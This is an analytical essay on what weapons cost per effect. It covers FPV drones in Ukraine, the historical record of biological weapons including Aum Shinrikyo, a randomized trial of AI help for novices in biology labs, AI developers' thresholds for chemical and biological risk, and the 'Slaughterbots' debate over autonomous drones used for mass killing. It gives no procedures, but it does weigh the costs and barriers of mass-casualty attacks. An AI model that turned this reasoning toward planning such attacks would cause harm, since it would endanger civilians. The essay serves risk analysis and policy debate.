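Drones have visibly changed how tank crews behave. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), the Ukrainian tank commander Valentyn Bohdanov recalls tanks fighting one another in the open earlier in the war. His own T-72 now stays hidden under webbing. A tank that has to stay hidden loses some of its value even if no drone ever hits it.

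### What a hit costs

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during six months on an FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. He reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target and exploded. Russian jamming brought down another 31 percent. In about 10 percent, the drone hit but its warhead failed. Interference from other drones caused at least 3 percent to fail, and Ukraine's own jammers about 3 percent more. The rest, roughly 10 percent, failed because of flat batteries, trees, power lines or pilot error.

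The average across the front was probably worse. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (February 2025) that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot. Most of those that hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it.

The table shows the cost per hit for a basic drone and for one that costs twice as much. Jajcay reports that adding a night camera or 10 kilometres of control cable roughly doubled the price.

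| Share of launches that hit | Cost per hit, $400 drone | Cost per hit, $800 drone |
|---|---|---|
| 43% (Jajcay's team) | $930 | $1,860 |
| 30% | $1,330 | $2,670 |
| 20% (the low end of RUSI's range) | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 10% | $4,000 | $8,000 |

A quarter of the drones Jajcay's team received had a fault that kept them from taking off. If none of these could be used for parts, the cost per hit in the first row would rise from $930 to $1,240.

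Jajcay gives a second success rate of 20 to 30 percent, which includes requests the team refused because of weather, faults or jamming. A refused request doesn't use up a drone, so this rate shouldn't be used to calculate the cost per hit. It does matter to an infantry commander who needs a strike within minutes.

FPV drones cost far less than the tanks they destroy, even when most launches fail. If a tank needed five hits and only one launch in five succeeded, destroying it would take 25 drones. At $400 each, they would cost $10,000, while the tank is worth about $3 million. At ten times the price, the drones would still cost only $100,000.

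Drones are harder to justify against infantry because mortars are a cheap alternative. Jajcay puts a sortie at about $500 in materiel and a mortar shell at less than $100, and says the team never struck anything beyond mortar range. The mortar could fire in under five minutes, while the drone took about 15. But these are prices per shot. At a 43 percent success rate, a drone hit costs about $1,160, so the mortar is cheaper per hit only if it needs fewer than about twelve shells. It may often need fewer when a reconnaissance drone corrects its aim, but without one it could easily need more against a single soldier in a trench.

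Jajcay's most damaging observation is that most of the team's sorties were sent to finish off targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already hit. Fewer than 10 percent of sorties achieved something only an FPV drone could do. If the share was 5 percent, each of those successes cost $10,000, which is more than the lowest reported price for a Switchblade loitering munition and well below the highest. Jajcay thinks NATO armies should buy mortars and a few better loitering munitions instead.

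This record comes from one team, which flew older radio-controlled drones and no cable-guided ones. Its commanders sometimes insisted on flying into known jamming, which lowered its success rate. The team also had mortars and shells. Many units had no shells in early 2024, so it made little difference to them that a mortar would have been cheaper.

### Brovdi's $878

DroneXL reports that Brovdi's forces spend $878 in materiel per kill, but "kill" may not mean a death. The same article describes Russian losses as soldiers "killed or incapacitated", and its figure of 388 confirmed losses a day in December 2025 appears to include the wounded. If the $878 is also per soldier killed or incapacitated, and half of those soldiers died, the cost per death would be about $1,760.

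The figure leaves out wages, training and satellite links. Brovdi describes a system of 15 functions, including jamming, surveillance and making explosives, and says that "a whole machine must work" behind every pilot who makes a kill. By a rough estimate, wages alone could add about $2,200 per confirmed loss, for a total of about $3,100. Ukraine has about 900,000 people in uniform, and Brovdi's forces make up 2 percent, or 18,000. If each costs $1,500 a month, their monthly pay comes to $27 million, which is spread over the roughly 12,000 losses they confirmed in December.

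National figures suggest that most units also use more drones per casualty than Brovdi's. Ukraine's defence minister counted 35,203 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in April 2026. If drones caused 80 percent of those casualties, and Ukraine was still using about 200,000 drones a month, it used about seven drones, worth roughly $2,800, for each casualty. The cost per casualty was somewhat lower because some of those drones were aimed at vehicles and guns, but the average was probably still two or three times Brovdi's figure. Critics say his units get preferential funding and unconditional backing from above.

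Either way, the drone remains cheap for what it does. Russia pays many recruits signing bonuses worth several times $3,100, before training or equipping them. The extra costs matter more to a buyer who lacks Ukraine's trained crews and surveillance network.

### Jammers, cables, nets and pilots

Russian jamming caused the first large change to the estimate. In 2023 most FPV drones used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. As jammers covered those bands, designers spread out across 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Russia and Ukraine both needed many more jammers to cover the same stretch of front. Designers then added digital links that hop between frequencies and software that can hold a target after the signal drops. When Russia switched its jammers on, its own drones in the area could not fly either.

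Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable need no radio link. On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented a Russian FPV drone that trailed an optical fibre back to its operator, and Ukrainians copied it about a week later. One manufacturer told Molloy that it had built such a drone in 2022, but that the cable was then extremely expensive, at $1,000 for 500 metres.

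Jajcay's figures make it possible to estimate when the cable is worth buying. The team lost 37 percent of its sorties to jamming and interference. If those sorties had succeeded as often as the rest, its hit rate would have risen from 43 to 68 percent. A cable-guided drone at $800 would then have cost about $1,180 per hit, compared with $930 for the radio version at its actual hit rate. The cable becomes cheaper per hit once jamming pushes the radio drone's success rate below about 34 percent, which RUSI estimated was the case in many sectors. Where jammers run continuously, the cable is the only option. It also lets a drone fly down stairwells and into basements, or sit beside a road for hours waiting for a vehicle.

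A 50-kilometre spool of cable used to cost about $300, but the Kyiv Independent reported a price of about $2,500 in May 2026. With a $350 drone and the same 68 percent hit rate, that would raise the cost per hit from about $1,000 to over $4,000. Russia and Ukraine both buy most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers. Russia relies on cable more heavily, so the increase hurt Russia more.

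The spool of fibre-optic cable also uses up payload, and the cable snags on branches. In the woods of the Kursk region, Russian drones had to fly slowly to protect their cables, and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Around Pokrovsk, discarded fibre has wrapped around the wheels and tracks of vehicles and stopped them.

Nets are the cheapest countermeasure. Both armies hang them over supply roads and gun positions, and a charity in Brittany has sent Ukraine old fishing nets. A drone that hits a net tangles its rotors or explodes too early. Pilots look for gaps or use one drone to open a hole for the next. If every target behind a net takes two drones instead of one, a cheap net doubles the attacker's cost per hit.

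Pilots have become harder to find than drones, although Hammes had expected cheap drones to do without the extensive training that artillery requires. Ukraine's basic course lasts about five weeks, but becoming highly proficient can take months. Most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job. Using eight million drones a year would require about 22,000 launches a day. If each crew managed ten launches a day, Ukraine would need 2,200 crews flying every day in any weather, plus others resting and training.

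Both sides therefore target the pilots. Russia's Rubicon units go after Ukrainian drone operators and jamming equipment, according to a RUSI assessment reported by Forces News. Watling explains that Russia wants to push operators farther from the front, which shortens the reach of their drones. Russia is also short of pilots. It planned to recruit students but reached only 16 percent of its target over four months, a Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent. Educated young Russians feared that the army would send them into infantry assaults instead.

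### Russia copies, the United States orders

Russia quickly adopted FPV drones. In April 2025 President Putin said that about 4,000 a day were going to the front, or some 120,000 a month, compared with the 200,000 that Ukraine was using. Russia reduced Ukraine's advantage by copying its tactics. Watling adds that Russia's problem became simpler as Ukraine came to depend on fewer kinds of weapon. The analyst Rob Lee thinks Russia closed much of the gap in 2025 and then fell behind again in 2026, partly because it lost access to Starlink. Russian operators also attack civilians. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, has compiled a list, which it warns is incomplete, of FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025.

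The United States had far more money than Ukraine but much less need for FPV drones. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025, the end of that period, it had delivered hundreds. Its early choices included the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that costs many times as much as an FPV drone.

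The next programme, Drone Dominance, is closer to the Ukrainian model. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to equip every squad with small attack drones by the end of the 2026 fiscal year. In December the Pentagon set out plans to spend about $1 billion in four rounds of purchases.

| | Target | Price per drone | Time it would last at Ukraine's 2025 rate of use |
|---|---|---|---|
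| Replicator, by August 2025 | Several thousand systems; hundreds delivered | Varied | Less than a day |
| Drone Dominance, first round, 2026 | 30,000 | $5,000 | Under five days |
| Drone Dominance, last round | 150,000 | $2,300 | About three weeks |

The American price is about twelve times the Ukrainian one, partly because American law keeps Chinese components out of military drones, while nearly all Ukrainian makers use them. At $5,000 a drone and Jajcay's 43 percent success rate, a hit would cost about $11,600. That is still very little to pay for hitting a tank, but the same money would buy over a hundred mortar shells.

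Some of the American delay reflects doubt about whether the weapon suits a richer army. Watling questions whether NATO forces preparing to retake ground should copy undermanned units defending a fixed line. Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles* reports that Justin Bronk, also of RUSI, has warned Western armies against depending on drones the way Ukraine does. Both warnings concern how far to rely on small drones, and neither is a reason to have none. An army that waited for a war to start would have to find its pilots then, and Ukraine needed about two years to build up its force.

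## Biological weapons and the claim that they are cheap

Biological weapons had a far more favourable cost estimate than any drone, yet few states built them and hardly anyone has used them, while Ukraine and Russia have bought FPV drones by the million. The estimate dates from 1969, and writers still repeat it. It puts the cost of causing civilian casualties at about $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons.

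### A dollar per square kilometre

Writers usually credit these figures to experts who appeared before a United Nations panel. *Biological weapons*, a fact sheet from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, attributes them only to "one analysis". U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, appointed the panel of 14 experts from 14 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and published their findings as *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969). The report's chapter on economics doesn't contain the four figures. They may come from testimony or from an outside calculation that later writers attached to the panel's name. They circulate without any explanation of how they were calculated.

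The panel did endorse a different comparison, which newspapers reported at the time. It covered several years of investment in each kind of weapon, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*.

| | Nuclear | Nerve gas | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular estimate, per square kilometre | $800 | $600 | $1 |
| Panel's estimate, whole programme | $5–10 billion | $1–5 billion | $1–5 billion |

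By the panel's figures, a nuclear programme cost between one and ten times as much as a biological one, compared with 800 times in the popular estimate. The panel also gave nerve gas and biological weapons the same cost range, while in the popular estimate their costs differ by a factor of 600.

The two sets of figures must cover different things. A state that had spent $1 billion on a programme would have to attack a billion square kilometres, about twice the surface of the Earth, to bring its average cost down to $1 per square kilometre. The $1 figure can therefore cover little more than the material, and leaves out research, testing, storage, trained staff and the means of delivery. It also assumes a large attack on civilians, and is based on the area attacked rather than the number of people who would fall ill. In the formula for cost per effect, it is close to a unit cost with every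 chance of success set to one.

The panel's experts knew that such a price was incomplete. They wrote that a squadron of modern bombers cost far more than the bombs it carried, and that no country could rely on chemical and biological weapons alone, so it would have to pay for them in addition to an ordinary army. They concluded that these weapons were "not a cheap substitute for other kinds of weapon". But U Thant wrote in the foreword to their report that countries could make them "quite cheaply, quickly and secretly in small laboratories or factories". The two statements are compatible if U Thant meant the material and the experts meant a working arsenal. The experts also thought that any developing country could somehow acquire a limited capability.

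### The poor man's atomic bomb

Chemical and biological weapons were soon being called "the poor man's atomic bomb". Livingstone and Douglass (1984) titled their book *CBW, the poor man's atomic bomb*, and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, then speaker of Iran's parliament, used the phrase in 1988 after Iraq had attacked Iranian troops with gas. Reaching Critical Will quotes the $1 figure and adds that the nickname is "not surprisingly" an old one. Other writers supported the phrase with evidence that wasn't about cost. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, cited a 1993 report to Congress that biological agents were hundreds to thousands of times deadlier than chemical ones. That comparison doesn't show whether a poor state could afford to build and use a biological weapon.

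Taken as a forecast, the slogan names the adopters, poor states and perhaps terrorists, but gives no date.

The belief that biological weapons were cheap, and so would spread, may have helped to prevent them from spreading. In November 1969, a few months after the panel reported, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* emphasises the pressure on Nixon over tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. Opponents of the programme also argued that a nuclear power gained little from a second way to kill the population of a city, and would lose a great deal if poorer countries learned to do it cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It has more than 180 member states but no system of inspection.

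### Who built them

The states that adopted biological weapons were mostly rich or powerful. Germany infected livestock during the First World War, and Japan used plague against Chinese civilians during the Second. Britain, Canada and the United States all had wartime programmes, and the American one employed nearly 4,000 people at its peak. Iraq, which started its programme in the 1980s, is the best-documented case of a middling state adopting them. It had some weapons ready in 1991 but did not use them. Pakistan, much poorer than the first adopters, built nuclear weapons despite the expense, as did North Korea.

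The Soviet Union had the largest programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of it who left for the United States in 1992, estimated that some 60,000 people had worked on it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention but continued the programme, and *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* reports that President Yeltsin admitted this in 1992. An accidental release from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, so a state could clearly make something lethal. But the Soviet programme was far larger than the small laboratory in U Thant's foreword.

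*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* counts 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons between 1915 and 2000. *The Germy Paradox* (Eukaryote Writes Blog, 2019) asks, if the weapons are as cheap and deadly as people fear, "then where are they?" It finds no major use since the Second World War and no occasion when a state came close.

Terrorists have tried to use biological weapons more often, with little effect. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* covers 565 attacks or attempts by non-state groups and individuals from 1990 to 2020. Of these, 123 involved biological agents, about four a year. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans and infected 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Some experts still doubt this, but if the FBI is right, the deadliest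 of these biological attacks came from someone with training that most terrorists lack.

In 2008 a commission set up by Congress forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, unless governments acted urgently. The physician Amesh Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that the commission thought a biological weapon the most likely. No biological attack with mass casualties followed. A defender of the forecast could say that governments did act, or that the poisoned letters sent to American officials in 2013 count as a use of such a weapon, though they killed nobody. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* argues that officials had treated the danger as imminent with little analysis of who the attackers might be or what skills they would have.

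### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo resembled the attacker these forecasts described more closely than anyone else has. It had thousands of members, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and recruits with university training in chemistry and biology, and its leader wanted mass death. It attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, but nobody is known to have fallen ill from them.

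The cult had more success with nerve gas. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) attributes the limited toll to poor-quality sarin and a crude method of release, without which casualties might have reached tens of thousands. The cult is commonly estimated to have spent about $30 million on its chemical weapons, which killed around 20 people in all, including those in an earlier attack. That comes to about $1.5 million per death. The average might have fallen if the police had not raided the cult two days after the Tokyo attack, but a group can spend a great deal before its first success.

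### What a recipe leaves out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the fullest explanation of these failures in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that the work is slow and expensive and rarely produces the expected results, however much a government spends. Living organisms react to small changes in handling, so written instructions are not enough. Workers also need tacit knowledge, meaning skill acquired through practice, usually alongside someone who already has it. A new Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, for example, had the procedures from an older site but still needed that site's specialists.

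Her second theme is organisation. Tacit knowledge is spread over many people, so a programme needs a stable team whose members talk to one another. Managers who fear leaks keep teams apart, and politicians who want quick results interrupt the work. Aum's leaders also valued loyalty above competence. Horowitz separates such organisational problems from the price of a weapon, and neither the $1 estimate nor the panel's larger one includes the chance that the organisation fails.

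Historians can study only the programmes that came to light, so a secret success would be missing from the record. The Soviet programme was wasteful, but it did produce weapons, so a lack of skill delays a determined state but may not stop it. People can also take their knowledge with them when they move, and suppliers now sell kits and services that do some of the work laboratories once had to learn.

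Other explanations have nothing to do with skill. Law and moral revulsion may hold states back, states may fear retaliation, above all from nuclear powers, or the weapons may have little military use. *The Risk of Anthrax* (Schneier, 2008) presents a blunt version of the last argument, that governments gave up biological weapons because conventional munitions gave "more bang for the buck". Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that the weapons have little military use because an attacker can't time or aim a contagious disease, and vaccinating its own population first would reveal the plan.

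The Soviet Union fits two of these explanations poorly, because it broke the treaty it had signed and kept spending on a weapon that supposedly had little military value. Fear of retaliation fits the Soviet case better, because a government can stockpile a weapon for years without daring to use it. None of the three explains Aum, which ignored the law, did not expect to survive in the ordinary way and had no military objective. Aum's shortage of skill and its disorganisation best explain its failure. Restraint and low military value probably matter more for states, most of which never began a programme and so never found out how hard it was.

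### A trial with 153 novices

If a lack of skill stops groups like Aum, an AI system that could teach that skill cheaply would remove the main obstacle. Language models had been beating experts on written biology tests, but those tests did not measure whether a model would help a beginner do better at a laboratory bench. Many people nevertheless took the results as a sign of uplift, meaning that a person could do more with the model than with the tools already available.

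Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus, using harmless materials. Their only training was in laboratory safety and, before they were assigned to groups, four hours on how to use AI. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

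The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| Share completing the three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by biologists and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

The forecasters expected about 21 people in the AI group to finish, but the whole trial had only nine successes. The forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial could not rule that out. With so few successes, the plausible range for the multiplier runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

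Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the three central tasks, compared with 55 percent of the others. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

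Some of the findings support the idea of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch somebody do the work, as more helpful than any single model, and the AI group's opinion of its models fell over the weeks. Other findings fit the idea less well. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. AI helped least with a task that depended on choosing the right materials, where the models often made errors of written knowledge that better models could correct.

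The trial was easier than a real attempt because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything or combine the steps into one project. It was also harder, because a determined group would have more than eight weeks and might include a trained biologist. Most important, the trial used models from mid-2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped to fund the trial and was consulted on parts of the design, but did not control the trial.

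### The developers' thresholds

AI companies have had to judge each new model without waiting for a trial like this. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, concerns help with existing weapons, and the higher, CB-2, concerns help with new ones. In 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the first but not the second. It called the second judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It made the same two judgments about Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes them as two releases of one model. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block some work in biology, and Mythos 5.1 has fewer.

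According to MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a model at CB-2 could replace the highly specialised experts whom a well-resourced team would need. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not. MCNAIR's reviewers noted how much this conclusion depends on tests that people have to run. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, says that Anthropic had recently narrowed the definition of CB-2 to replacing scarce experts, and worries that the new definition may overlook other routes. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

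These judgments are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and the company making them sells the model. Hong and colleagues studied beginners, while Anthropic is increasingly concerned about teams that already have money, laboratories and some training. Such teams can recognise a wrong answer, which Hong and colleagues suggest novices often cannot. If the concern is justified, AI would help the kinds of organisation that built biological weapons in the past before it helped lone amateurs. A model can carry out much of a hacking attack or a fraud by itself, but somebody still has to do the physical work of making a biological weapon.

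### One success

A common reply to this record is that one success could outweigh decades of failure. Part of the reasoning appears in a discussion of doomsday machines on the Nuclear Secrecy blog, where the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that the cheaper a means of destruction is, the more people can get it, and some of them will be disturbed enough to use it. A disease can also keep spreading, so the number of weapons doesn't limit the harm as it does with drones, which harm roughly one target per launch.

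The record of failures is also too short to be very reassuring. If 123 independent attempts had produced no mass-casualty attack, the true success rate could be as high as 2.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With four attempts a year, that rate would mean about one such attack every ten years. Most of the 123 were not serious attempts at mass killing, and excluding those leaves even less evidence. Five serious failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 45 percent.

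If the chance of an attack that kills a million people were one in a thousand each year, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year, even if no attack happened for centuries. If AI multiplied the chance by 1.4, the average would rise by 400 deaths a year, and at 2.6 it would rise by 1,600. A change too small for a trial of 153 people to detect could therefore justify expensive precautions. The one in a thousand figure is invented, however, and nobody has a good way of measuring the real one. The multiplier is also uncertain, because Hong and colleagues estimated it for a novice attempting a single task. An attack needs a series of tasks, so small gains at each could compound, or one task that AI does not help with could stop the attempt.

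## Autonomous microdrones as weapons of mass killing

A biological weapon takes skilled people at every stage, which is probably the main reason so few groups have made one. Some AI researchers have argued since 2017 that small armed drones could spread much further, because software would supply the skill and anyone can copy software. If drones could find and attack people without a pilot, someone with money but few followers could buy enough of them to kill on a scale that used to take an army. No one is known to have done this, so the forecast is untested.

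### The film and its premise

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, released an eight-minute film called *Slaughterbots*. In the film, the head of a fictional company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, and says that a $25 million order of them could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and student activists. Diplomats saw the film at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that month, and it drew over two million views on YouTube.

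Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had the idea for the film, explained it in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He was worried about what he calls scalability, not the *Terminator*-style takeover that a senior Pentagon official had assured him would not happen. An attack with ten thousand piloted drones needs many trained pilots, but if software chooses the targets, the size of the attack depends only on how many drones the attacker can buy. Russell conceded that this advantage matters only for large attacks. A group with a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", he said, because humans were still better at the job.

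The film's sales pitch offers enough drones to kill half a city for $25 million. In a city of a million people, that comes to $50 per death, which has to cover the drone, everything that supports it and every drone that fails. *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (Weaver, 2017) gave a separate estimate the same month. Weaver, a security researcher who also ran a small drone company, thought a $10 million budget would be enough to get the manufacturing cost down to about $200 a drone in large quantities. At that price, the film's $25 million would buy 125,000 drones, a quarter of the number needed even if every one killed somebody.

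### Ten billion drones

Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on catastrophic risks, asked in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018) whether drones could kill everyone on Earth. The cheapest small camera drones sold for $30, and he rounded the world's population up to 10 billion. One drone per person would cost $300 billion, which he considered too much for either terrorists or superpowers.

Turchin then took $100 billion as the most a superpower would pay, based on the largest American weapons projects, such as a new class of nuclear missile submarines, which cost more than that over several years. Spread over 10 billion people, that budget allows $10 a drone. To judge whether the price could fall that far, Turchin used a standard industrial rule of thumb that a thousandfold increase in output cuts the unit cost about sevenfold. After such an increase, a drone that costs just under $10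 in bulk would cost about $1.30.

Rounding up the population hardly matters, since $30 for each of today's 8.3 billion people still comes to about $250 billion. The larger problem is that the estimate counts only the drones. Turchin calls the model oversimplified because it ignores defences and the attacker's motives and assumes that every drone reaches a victim and kills. In the formula for cost per effect, these simplifications set support costs to zero and all four chances to one, as the $1 estimate for biological weapons did. Turchin also points out that small drones can fly for only about ten minutes, so whatever carried them would cost more than the drones.

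Putting in a price or a success rate from Ukraine changes the total a great deal.

| Case | Price per drone | Chance that a drone succeeds | Cost for 10 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin's first estimate | $30 | 100% | $300 billion |
| Turchin's budget ceiling | $10 | 100% | $100 billion |
| Ceiling price, low Ukrainian success rate | $10 | 20% | $500 billion |
| Ukrainian FPV price and low success rate | $400 | 20% | $20 trillion |

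The last figure is over seven times what the world's governments spent on their armed forces in 2024, and it excludes delivery. The success rate comes from attacks on soldiers who had jammers and nets, so it may be too low for civilians who have neither. Turchin argues that billions of people would have no useful protection, and that even if soldiers and people in bunkers each required hundreds of drones to kill, they would add only about a billion drones to the total. But his argument assumes people would go on living as they do now while somebody built ten billion drones. British planners made a similar mistake in the 1930s, when they applied a casualty rate from 1917 to cities that would have shelters.

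Turchin concluded that extinction by drones alone was "possible, but unlikely", and put the probability at about 1 percent, a judgement that doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Such an extinction would require general AI to arrive late, drones to become extremely cheap, defences to lag, and hostile powers to stockpile swarms as they once stockpiled warheads. Turchin thought drones were much more likely to add to the damage of a world war also fought with nuclear and biological weapons.

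The paper also suggests industry could make tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s. Ukraine, one of the two largest makers of small armed drones, made about 3 million in 2025. Its manufacturers say they could make 8 million a year, and at that rate 10 billion would take 1,250 years.

### Scharre's reply and Russell's answer

Most of the debate has been about smaller, city-scale attacks. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon working group behind its policy on autonomous weapons, responded to the film in December 2017. In an extract published by his think tank, CNAS (2017), he calls it "very much science fiction" and says its slick production hides leaps of logic.

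Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the central passage, in which Scharre lists four things the film assumes:

1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
2. No effective defence against them exists.
3. Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre rated the film's assumptions from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful", and thought that even chicken wire would defeat its drones. He accepted that somebody could build them. He also thought it was already too late to stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nobody can stop them from using cars.

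Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and two colleagues published a point-by-point answer in January 2018. Turchin summarises it as arguing that states have reasons to build large drone forces, that defending against drones is hard, and that terrorists could obtain many drones and use them together. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Russell said that a working prototype was already possible and that mass production was the remaining barrier. He argued that no agency could catch everyone who built a few drones, but that a treaty with inspections, like the one on chemical weapons, could stop factories from building them by the hundred thousand.

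Two years later, in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell compared the drones to Kalashnikov rifles, 75 million of which are in private hands. He expected some of the drones to leak as small arms do, because companies already advertised weapons that choose their own targets, whereas no company sells biological weapons. Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons and terrorism, agreed about swarms of small quadcopters, but thought that only advanced states and perhaps some middling powers such as Turkey would have very large swarms working across air, land and sea.

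The Kalashnikov comparison depends on Scharre's first assumption. The rifle spread because it was useful to any army and states made it in enormous numbers for their own soldiers. A tiny drone that kills anyone in its path is far less useful to an army, because it could kill the army's own troops. If no government makes such drones in bulk, few can leak to others.

In his last contribution, excerpted at CNAS (2018), Scharre said that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how institutions would react. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) then made a forecast that can be checked. He expected armed groups to launch more and larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually with drones that cooperate. But he thought the attacks were unlikely to reach a scale that justified calling the drones weapons of mass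 destruction.

About three years after the film came out, a sceptic challenged its premise in an online forum discussion of the essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*. The sceptic wrote that nobody was publicly developing such drones, which suggested that they were neither easy to make nor very useful, and that no non-state group could order hundreds of thousands of them. The reply was that the film had been speculative, that companies were already selling related weapons, and that smaller states were a much greater danger than terrorists. That reply gave up much of the film's story, in which the killers are unknown and could be anyone.

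### Choussat's case that few barriers remain

Felix Choussat of the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, revived the forecast with evidence from Ukraine. Choussat (2026) notes that small drones have been decisive there even though 75 percent of some types never reach a target. People still fly most of them, with software taking over only for the final approach. Choussat explains that a battlefield drone has to tell friend from enemy under camouflage, ignore decoys and find the weak points of armoured vehicles, and that only people can do these things well so far.

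Choussat argues that someone who wants to kill civilians at random doesn't need to solve the hardest unsolved problem in military autonomy, so that problem would not prevent a massacre. Choussat also thinks the price will be manageable. A module that lets an FPV drone finish its attack without a signal costs about $500, and Choussat expects a complete system to cost thousands of dollars within years, if it doesn't already. That is hundreds of times Turchin's $10, which would make killing everyone too expensive, but not an attack on one city.

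Choussat argues that jamming doesn't work on drones that need no signal, that very small drones look like birds on radar, and that nets and interceptors can protect particular places but not a whole city. The most likely users are rogue states without nuclear weapons that want to deter stronger enemies. The great powers would gain little because they already have nuclear weapons. Choussat concludes that ethics and competition from more useful military projects are holding these weapons back more than any engineering problem is.

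Choussat also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, as *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, where readers raised several objections. They argued that terrorists already have simpler and cheaper ways to kill, and that past attacks show roughly how often they use them. The software would also need repeated testing, they said, which is hard for a group that has few skilled members and is watched by intelligence services. They added that states inspect goods at their borders and would tighten the checks after first finding smuggled drones. One reader thought that a weak state would hold such drones in reserve to deter invasion, as nuclear states do with their warheads, because drones had proved much better at denying ground to an enemy than at attacking far from home.

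Choussat agreed that terrorists would not be the first to get the weapon, but replied that major armies would make autonomous drones in such numbers that smugglers and friendly governments could pass them on, as Iran's drones reached the Houthis. This answers the objection about testing, because a state would already have tested the drones. But it makes the forecast depend on governments mass-producing the right kind of drone, which was the first thing Scharre doubted. Armies would design their autonomous drones to pick out vehicles, guns and soldiers, and nobody in the discussion settled how easily a buyer could adapt them for use against a crowd.

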